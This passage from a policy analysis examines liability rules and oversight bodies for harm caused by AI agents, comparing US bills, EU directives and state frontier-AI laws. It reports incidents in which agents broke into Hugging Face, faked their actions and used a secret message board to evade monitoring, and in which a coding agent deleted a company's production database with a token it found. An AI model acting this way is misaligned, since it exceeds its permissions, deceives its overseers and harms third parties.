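The theorem would be hard to apply to OpenAI even if its lemma were sound. Its proof requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome, but anyone who could have stopped the run on 27 June affected everything that came after. The theorem also does not cover loops of AI agents without people, and the message board was mostly such a loop.

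### Responsibility without the limit on foresight

The impossibility disappears if we drop the foreseeability axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga give an example in which someone who could foresee an outcome with a probability of only 0.3 bears half the responsibility, and the other three axioms still hold. That person could equally bear all of it, as a company does under strict liability, however little it could have foreseen.

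Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $10 million, and that the loop consisted of two OpenAI employees and two AI agents with an autonomy of 0.8. If we accept the theorem's limits, the employees could bear at most $4 million between them. Another $4 million would fall on the agents, which own nothing, and nobody would be responsible for the remaining $2 million. Under strict liability OpenAI would owe the full $10 million.

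The example also shows a weakness in the completeness axiom. Shares assigned to software count towards the total, so the shares can add up to 1 and still leave the victim without most of the money. Shares of blame need not add up to 1 at all, because several parties can each be fully to blame, as with the hired thief. In Bovens's sense of accountability, OpenAI's leaders and its on-call staff can each owe a full explanation of their own conduct.

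New bills may provide a legal basis for strict liability. Under existing American law, Hugging Face could argue for it on the ground that testing AI agents' hacking abilities is so dangerous that reasonable care cannot make it safe. OpenAI's findings weaken that argument, because they suggest that monitoring would have caught the agents in time. But the same findings would help Hugging Face in an ordinary negligence claim, since it could point to a precaution that OpenAI already had and to the run that OpenAI's staff allowed to continue on 27 June.

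## Liability rules: two American bills and a European directive

Hugging Face can draw on OpenAI's own reports, but other victims of AI agents will have less evidence, or will face a company that took every reasonable precaution. Members of the US Congress made two proposals for such cases in October 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply a test of reasonable care to hacking by AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay for harm no matter how careful they had been. The European Union has already adopted a form of strict liability for a narrower set of losses in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026.

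### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration thinks existing liability law works better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This argument has some merit, because a court can see what went wrong, while a regulator has to guess in advance which designs are dangerous. But the White House has also wanted to limit liability. Its March 2026 policy framework asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability rules and not to hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum.

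Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Suppose an employee of a security company breaks into a hospital's network during a test. She has committed a crime, and the hospital can sue the company, which is vicariously liable even if it supervised her well. If an AI agent does the same thing, there is no employee whose wrong the law can attribute to the company, so the hospital has to show that the company itself did something wrong. If the company intended no harm and took reasonable care, the hospital may get nothing.

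Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on Hugging Face, you would have an indictment with a confession in it (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge for such incidents under the present law.

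Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks companies could no longer claim ignorance after the first few break-ins. This is a good argument that they know agents sometimes break into computers, but it falls short of what the Act requires because it doesn't show that they know when an agent is breaking into a particular computer. Repeated incidents are much better evidence of recklessness or negligence than of intent.

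Weil's gap is therefore real but probably smaller than the quotation suggests, because many victims can point to a precaution the company skipped. Some others may be able to sue under product liability law, though the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, notes that American courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. Relying on existing law means waiting for judges to decide this, and the first victims would pay for the lawsuits.

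### Hawley and Murphy: reasonable limits on hacking

The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law to cover both developers and operators. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it acted recklessly. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against either, and Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

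Before publishing the bill, Hawley had described it as covering "reckless design" by AI firms and "reckless deployment" by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk. The bill's "should have known" test is easier to meet because it can cover a developer who never thought about the risk. Under this test, a company could not protect itself by not testing what its agents can do. It is also a low threshold for sending someone to prison, and courts might demand clear proof of who in the company was responsible for the safeguards.

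Victims would benefit only if they could sue too. The hacking law already lets people sue if they suffer a loss, usually of at least $5,000 in a year, but it excludes suits for the negligent design of software. Failing to build reasonable safeguards into an agent seems very much like negligent design. Unless the bill overrode that exclusion, its civil liability for developers would do little for a company like Hugging Face.

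The bill also covers only harm caused by hacking. If an agent gives a patient the wrong dose or sells a pension fund's shares by mistake, the victims would have to rely on existing law.

### Trahan: liability without carelessness

Trahan published the draft CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, who would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Under this kind of strict liability, the claimant still has to prove that she suffered harm and that the developer's system caused it. She does not have to find out how the developer tested the system or what a more careful company would have done.

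This matters most when the developer holds the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which has drafted its own model bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence if the design, training and safety choices are secret. It would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Ohm also told senators that developers should face strict liability. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne argues that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders, because those outsiders bear whatever risk remains.

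The draft's weakness is that it may hold the developer liable for harm that another company could have prevented. A bank might connect a model to its payment system, turn off the approval step and ignore the manual. If the model then sends a stranger's money to the wrong account, strict liability would make the developer pay the stranger for the bank's recklessness. The developer could try to recover the money from the bank or charge banks more, but the price would have to reflect how each customer used the model.

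A less drastic option is to treat AI as a product. The earlier AI LEAD Act, as summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would let attorneys general and private claimants sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. The design claims would fall short of strict liability in many American courts, which find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Deciding whether one existed is close to deciding whether the developer was careful.

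### What the European directive covers

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024) gives individuals a right to compensation for harm from defective products. It expressly includes software, whether it comes on a disk, inside a robot or through the cloud. The only software it excludes is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive treats a developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Companies cannot exclude their liability by contract. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

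Suppose a family uses an AI agent to run its heating. On a freezing night the agent turns off the boiler, the pipes burst, and the water does €30,000 of damage. The family has to prove that the damage occurred, that the agent was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how people can be expected to use the product, its cybersecurity, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so "the agent may make mistakes" in the terms of use would not protect the company. It is harder to decide how many mistakes people are entitled to expect from software known to be fallible. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an agent that turns off the boiler once in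 a million nights might not be defective.

The directive helps the family with evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant records, such as the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company does not disclose the records.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage.
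- The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the logs are so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court will presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the family shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a power cut stopped the boiler.

The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. National legislatures may remove this defence in some circumstances. Where it remains, it brings back some of the argument about foreseeability that strict liability is supposed to avoid. The defence is limited, though, because the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available anywhere, not what the company's own engineers knew. A company that can still update the agent also remains responsible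 for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for work, as well as the loss of data used even partly for work. It also excludes breaches of privacy, discrimination, and financial loss that does not follow from a covered harm. Only individuals can claim, so if the same agent had flooded an accountancy firm's office, the firm could not have used the directive.

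### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to cover some of what the first leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims against deployers and claims for harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Claimants would still have had to prove that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, but the court could then, in some cases, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output.

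In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The withdrawal became formal that October. Several governments and industry groups thought the proposal was unnecessary alongside the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act, and the Commission had promised to cut regulation to make European companies more competitive. Axel Voss, who was handling the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that companies would face different liability rules in each country.

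The two directives overlapped only partly. The job applicant whom a hiring model rejected because of her year of cancer treatment has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data, so she has no claim under the Product Liability Directive. Without the second directive, she depends on national discrimination and privacy law, which may or may not be generous.

| | Hawley and Murphy's bill | Trahan's draft | EU directive |
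|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is liable** | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers | Manufacturers, including software developers, and some importers and representatives |
| **Who can bring a case** | Federal and state attorneys general, and victims where civil suits are possible | Third parties who suffer harm | Individuals, but not companies |
| **For what** | Hacking | Harm by AI systems | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
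| **What they must prove** | Developer: missing safeguards, and that it knew or should have known of the ability to hack. Operator: recklessness | Harm and its cause | Damage, defect and causation, with the help of presumptions |

### A precaution worth $3 million

The choice between these rules depends partly on which precautions they lead companies to take. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, and monitoring software that costs $1.5 million a year would reduce that chance to 2%. The expected annual harm would fall from $5 million to $2 million, so the software would be worth $3 million a year, twice its price.

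**Negligence.** In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test, a company that goes without the monitoring software is negligent. If the company is rich, it can expect to pay $5 million in damages without the software and nothing with it, so it buys the software. But victims bear the remaining $2 million a year of expected harm.

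They must also be able to prove that the precaution was missing. If they succeed only one time in four, the company's expected bill without monitoring is $1.25 million, less than the software costs, so even a rich company would save money by skipping it.

Under strict liability, a rich company again buys the software because it saves $3 million. It also pays victims the remaining $2 million, and they do not need to know how it monitored its agents. Its total cost is $3.5 million a year. If the agent is worth only $3 million a year to the company and nothing to anyone else, the company will withdraw it, which is the right result. Under negligence, the company would keep it, because it would pay only for the monitoring.

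Strict liability can discourage innovation when much of an agent's value goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose an agent earns its company $3 million and saves other people $5 million by finding security flaws in public software. The total benefit is $8 million against a cost of $3.5 million, but under strict liability the company would still withdraw the agent because it can collect only the $3 million.

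Neither rule works well if the company has only $20 million, since it can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, the monitoring software would save it 3% of $20 million, or $0.6 million, so it wouldn't spend $1.5 million on the software. Negligence gives it a slightly better incentive, because the software would free it from liability altogether and save it 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, but that is still less than the software's price. The company would need $30 million in assets for the software to be worth buying under negligence, and $50 million under strict liability. Trahan's proposal would therefore do less than one might expect to make small developers careful, even though it is harsher than negligence.

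**Compulsory insurance.** Suppose the law requires the company to carry $100 million of cover. An insurer that can verify whether the company runs the monitoring software would charge about $2 million if it does and $5 million if it doesn't, plus the insurer's own costs. The company now buys the software because doing so saves $3 million on its premium. An insurer that can't verify the monitoring has to charge every company the same price, which removes the incentive to buy it.

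The requirement would also force a start-up with $20 million to spend $3.5 million a year on monitoring and insurance before it had sold anything. The start-up may not find an insurer at all, because there are few past losses from which to estimate the risk, and because of the shared failures that Zucca describes. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, began offering them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Reactor owners had a similar problem in the 1950s. The United States made them buy the available insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and capped their liability beyond that. Victims of a very large accident would depend on Congress for compensation above the cap.

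**Punitive damages** help when companies escape liability for some of the harm they do. If victims trace the harm to the right agent only a quarter of the time, strict liability makes the monitoring worth only $0.75 million to a rich company, so the company skips it. Multiplying the damages by four restores the monitoring's value to the full $3 million. If a court triples the damages when victims can already trace every harm, the company will spend up to $9 million on a precaution worth $3 million, or withdraw the agent. Neither award would change what the company with $20 million does, because it could not pay even the ordinary damages.

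The table assumes that victims can always prove their case. A precaution is worth buying if it saves the company more than $1.5 million.

| Rule | Saving for a company with $20 million | Saving for a rich company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $1 million: skips it | $5 million: buys it |
| Strict liability | $0.6 million: skips it | $3 million: buys it |
| Strict liability with $100 million of insurance | $3 million: buys it | $3 million: buys it |
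| Strict liability with triple damages | $0.6 million: skips it | $9 million: buys it |

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits. A legislature could give developers immunity if they accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. This would protect the agent that finds security flaws, but the victims of an audited agent would bear the $2 million. A compensation fund could pay them quickly without anybody proving fault. But if every developer contributed the same amount, careful developers would subsidise careless ones, so contributions would have to vary with risk, as insurance premiums do.

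### Weil's answer to disasters nobody could pay for

Insurance stops working when the possible harm exceeds what any company or insurer could pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes strict liability for harm from the dangerous features of advanced AI, compulsory insurance with coverage that increases with a system's potential danger, and a new use of punitive damages. After a smaller accident that a company can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster the company had risked.

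Suppose releasing an agent carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion afterwards. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, such as the agent disabling one town's power supply, which would do $5 million of damage. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the company can expect to pay $100 million of them on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The company then has a reason to reduce the risk of the disaster before it happens.

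This is a clever way to make a company take account of a disaster that would bankrupt it, but it works only if preventing the lesser accident also helps to prevent the larger one. Otherwise, a company could fix the minor failures and leave the dangerous ones. Weil would therefore concentrate punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.

The court's estimate would also be very uncertain. If the chance of disaster was one in 1,000, the award should be $10 billion, and nobody has the data to settle which figure is right. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil would not require. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award here would be 200 times. Strict liability and insurance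 do not face that obstacle, so they are the more practical parts of the proposal.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

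Crane said the token had been made for managing web addresses, but Railway's system let it do anything, including delete the live data, without asking for confirmation. Railway also kept its backups on the same volume, so they were lost with the data. The latest separate copy was three months old. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data, which limited the damage.

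Each company could reasonably blame another. Anthropic's model acted on an unverified assumption when it should have checked with the user. Cursor let it run a destructive command. Railway issued a token without limits and stored the backups with the original data. PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup of its own.

Hawley and Murphy's bill would probably not help PocketOS. Since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the hacking law has applied to people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not to people who misuse access they have. The token opened the part of Railway's system that held the database, so the deletion looks more like misuse of access. PocketOS could answer that it had never given the agent the token. But PocketOS had put the agent to work, so it would also be the operator under the bill, which would complicate its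 claim to be the victim.

Trahan's draft is more promising for claimants, since they would not have to show that Anthropic was careless. But if it protects only third parties, the rental businesses would have a better claim than PocketOS, which chose to use the agent. A court would also have to decide whether the agent's developer was Anthropic, which trained the model, or Cursor, which turned it into a tool that could run commands.

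PocketOS could not claim under the European directive, even if the company were in Berlin and the deletion happened in 2027, because it is not an individual and it used the data for work. A tourist who lost a booking could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. If the same agent had deleted a private person's family photographs, she could claim, and the court would presume a defect if the malfunction was obvious. She would recover little if she could restore the photographs from a free backup.

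PocketOS would therefore have to rely mainly on contracts and negligence. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and they disagree about whether data counts as property. Suppose PocketOS overcomes these obstacles, its loss is $300,000, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to Anthropic, 25% to Cursor, 40% to Railway and 25% to PocketOS. Suppose also that its contracts cap Cursor's and Railway's liability at $5,000 each, and that it has no contract with Anthropic.

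| Rule | Anthropic | Cursor | Railway | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of fault, without contract limits | $30,000 | $75,000 | $120,000 | $75,000 |
| Shares of fault, with contract limits | $30,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $260,000 |
| Strict liability for the model developer, less PocketOS's share | $225,000 | $0 | $0 | $75,000 |
| European directive | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |

With the limits, Railway pays $5,000 although it has the largest share of the fault. Strict liability for the model developer compensates PocketOS much better, but makes Anthropic pay for damage done with a token that Railway designed. Anthropic could insist that tool makers connect its models only to cloud services that require confirmation before deleting anything. Putting some of the cost on Railway directly is simpler, because one confirmation step would protect all its customers from accidental deletions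 by any agent or programmer.

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. They would also recognise partial duties. For example, Anthropic might have to warn Cursor that its model sometimes guesses when credentials fail, even if only Cursor could block the command. This approach fits the PocketOS case well, because all four companies had some control and none could see the whole chain. Custers and colleagues concede that the approach might discourage innovation. A small tool maker could also spend more on proving that it owed no duty than on paying its share of the loss.

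The rental businesses have a simpler claim than PocketOS. They paid PocketOS to keep their bookings, so they can sue it for breach of contract without knowing which model it used. If PocketOS's terms limit that claim to a month's fees, the businesses bear most of their own loss, although they had no say in which agent, token or backup was used.

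## Oversight bodies for frontier AI developers

An oversight body can question a developer before anyone gets hurt, and it can look into failures that happened to do no damage. A court has to wait for someone to suffer a loss and sue, and then it examines only that case. PocketOS's customers, for example, could do nothing about the coding agent until it had deleted their bookings. The bodies that oversee developers of the strongest models are very new, and most know only what the companies tell them.

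### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the amended act as closer to California's law but still markedly different in places. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though its main duties start in 2028.

*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates,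 had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate how much computing power it will use before it starts training, but computing power is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it has to report incidents only for models above the threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports for its other models. From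 2027, a California department must recommend every year whether to change the definitions.

Large developers must publish and comply with a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

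| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe it occurred |
| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
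| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only each state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table.

Each company writes the framework by which the state will judge it, which is a weakness because vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken its promises quietly.

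### Information and questions

Illinois comes closest to giving the state independent information. The auditor must see the unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and may redact the report before giving the state a copy. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the duties on frameworks and disclosure, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer had followed a bad plan.

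The statutes do less to help the states get information from developers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power of its own to demand documents or interview staff. New York requires each large developer to name three people to receive official inquiries, but does not explicitly require the developer to answer them. However, New York's new office can make rules and can require more information after an incident, which could make it the most useful of the three bodies. The attorneys general can investigate under their general powers, as California's did by issuing subpoenas to OpenAI.

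SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that the law required a report. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which has four definitions. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents faked their actions, and they used an internal service as a secret message board, so the fourth definition might apply. But the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking instead, so it is debatable whether that exception applies.

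OpenAI's third warning, on 5 July, was that an unauthorised user had taken full control of one of its services. An overseer would have wanted to know this before OpenAI resumed the tests two days later, but all three laws are written mainly for disasters. They would work better if they also required reports of near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

### Eight minutes of revenue

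Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). A $1 million fine would be about 0.006% of that. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the $3 million maximum fine for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes' revenue.

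Suppose a developer of this size learns of an incident just before it launches a new model, and expects that reporting it would delay the launch by a week. The company earns about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would add 1% to that, the delay would cost $13 million. Even if the state were certain to discover the concealment and impose the maximum fine for a first violation, the company would save $12 million by not reporting the incident.

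Besides the fine, concealing an incident would bring the company bad press, and anyone who later sued over the incident could use the concealment as evidence. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI could also cost the company much more than SB 53's penalties. Still, a flat maximum fine is badly designed for this industry because it bears hardest on the smallest companies it covers. A $1 million fine is about 18 hours' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and less for a larger one.

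### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a developer of a general-purpose model can face a fine of 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $17 billion a quarter, the fine could be about $2 billion.

Developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

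These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. On paper, this covers all three stages of accountability better than any of the state laws. The Commission has had these enforcement powers for four months, which is too short a time to know how it will use them.

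The Act would also have been hard to apply to the Hugging Face case, because it generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Legislators apparently assumed that the danger would begin when customers got access.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and their requirements include human oversight and record-keeping. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These protections for job applicants and people who claim benefits will therefore start later than regulation of the AI models themselves.

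### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, can question AI companies without any new law. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported its investigation on 30 September, the day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. In mid-October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) described subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

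The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that an AI agent is a separate actor. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him telling a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that people don't treat a tool as the problem when it carries out an instruction. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) also reports his view that the human operators are accountable.

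Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what it had been told. This is wrong about the Hugging Face case, where the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and about PocketOS, whose agent broke the explicit safety rules the company had given it. His conclusion still holds, because it does not depend on whether the system obeyed. OpenAI chose the test, the network and the level of monitoring, and it would be strange for a company to be less accountable when its system ignored instructions than when it followed them.

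Nothing Ferguson said in Austin is binding law. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that two years earlier Ferguson had opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought the agency was stretching its powers by penalising a company for what its customers might do with a general-purpose tool. On the same day, according to Brinsa, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. The positions are consistent if the test is the company's own conduct and claims. On that test, OpenAI would be a much easier target than Rytr, since no customer stood between the company and its agents.

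The FTC is well equipped to investigate, but its sanctions are weaker. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company violates it. It also has to connect a safety failure to consumers, which is difficult when the victim is another technology company. State laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks may help, because a company that ignores its published framework has arguably deceived its customers.

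### The Super Intelligence Force and a kill switch

President Trump announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes the Force's warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

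That sounds like a forum, but the words quoted contain no deadline, definition of an incident or penalty. The federal government can certainly make life difficult for a company that annoys it, so the companies may well comply. A company that wants to obey still has to guess what counts, though, and the public has no way to check whether the Force treats a favoured company more gently. Clayton also serves at the president's pleasure, so a change of mood in the White House could end the demand overnight. (The Justice Department's similarly named task force has a different job, which is to stop "bad actors" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*.)

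Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is meant to put into practice an accord with six developers, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the best-known American body of this kind, FINRA, a private organisation that can fine stockbrokers and ban them from the business. FINRA is effective because brokers generally have to join and the SEC can overrule it. An AI body without those two features would be little more than a voluntary association. The Force had started work by 16 October with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so its plans may become clearer early in 2027.

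The proposed AI Kill Switch Act draws attention to a power missing from the three state laws, the power to order a developer to stop. This could matter far more than a $1 million fine. If an official had known about the unauthorised user and been able to halt OpenAI's tests on 5 July, Hugging Face would probably not have been affected. But the official would have had to learn about the user from the company, so the power to stop a developer would be of little use without a duty to report near misses. A stop order would also have no effect on copies of a model that other people had already downloaded. Because a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, any such law should specify who may give the order, on what evidence, and how quickly a court can review it.

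### OpenAI as its own overseer

OpenAI has adopted some controls that go beyond what the state laws require. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

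OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Safety cases come from older dangerous industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to submit a safety case to a regulator, which had to accept it before they could operate. At OpenAI, the people who make the argument and the people who accept it work for the same company, so even excellent reviewers know that a rejection would harm their employer.

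The pauses were expensive, and OpenAI deserves some credit for them. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, how much to stop and when the problem was fixed. If it had resumed too early, nobody outside the company would have been in a position to object.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking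 to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts are plausible. A company whose secrets could help an attacker needs rules about sharing them, and those rules have to apply to safety researchers too. But METR cannot do its work if the people who know most are afraid to talk to it. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, because OpenAI carried out the investigation, judged the result and chose the punishment.

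SB 53 might not have protected the researchers. It covers employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to METR. If the researchers had taken such a concern to the attorney general, they would have needed to show only that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to outside evaluators that the developer has engaged.

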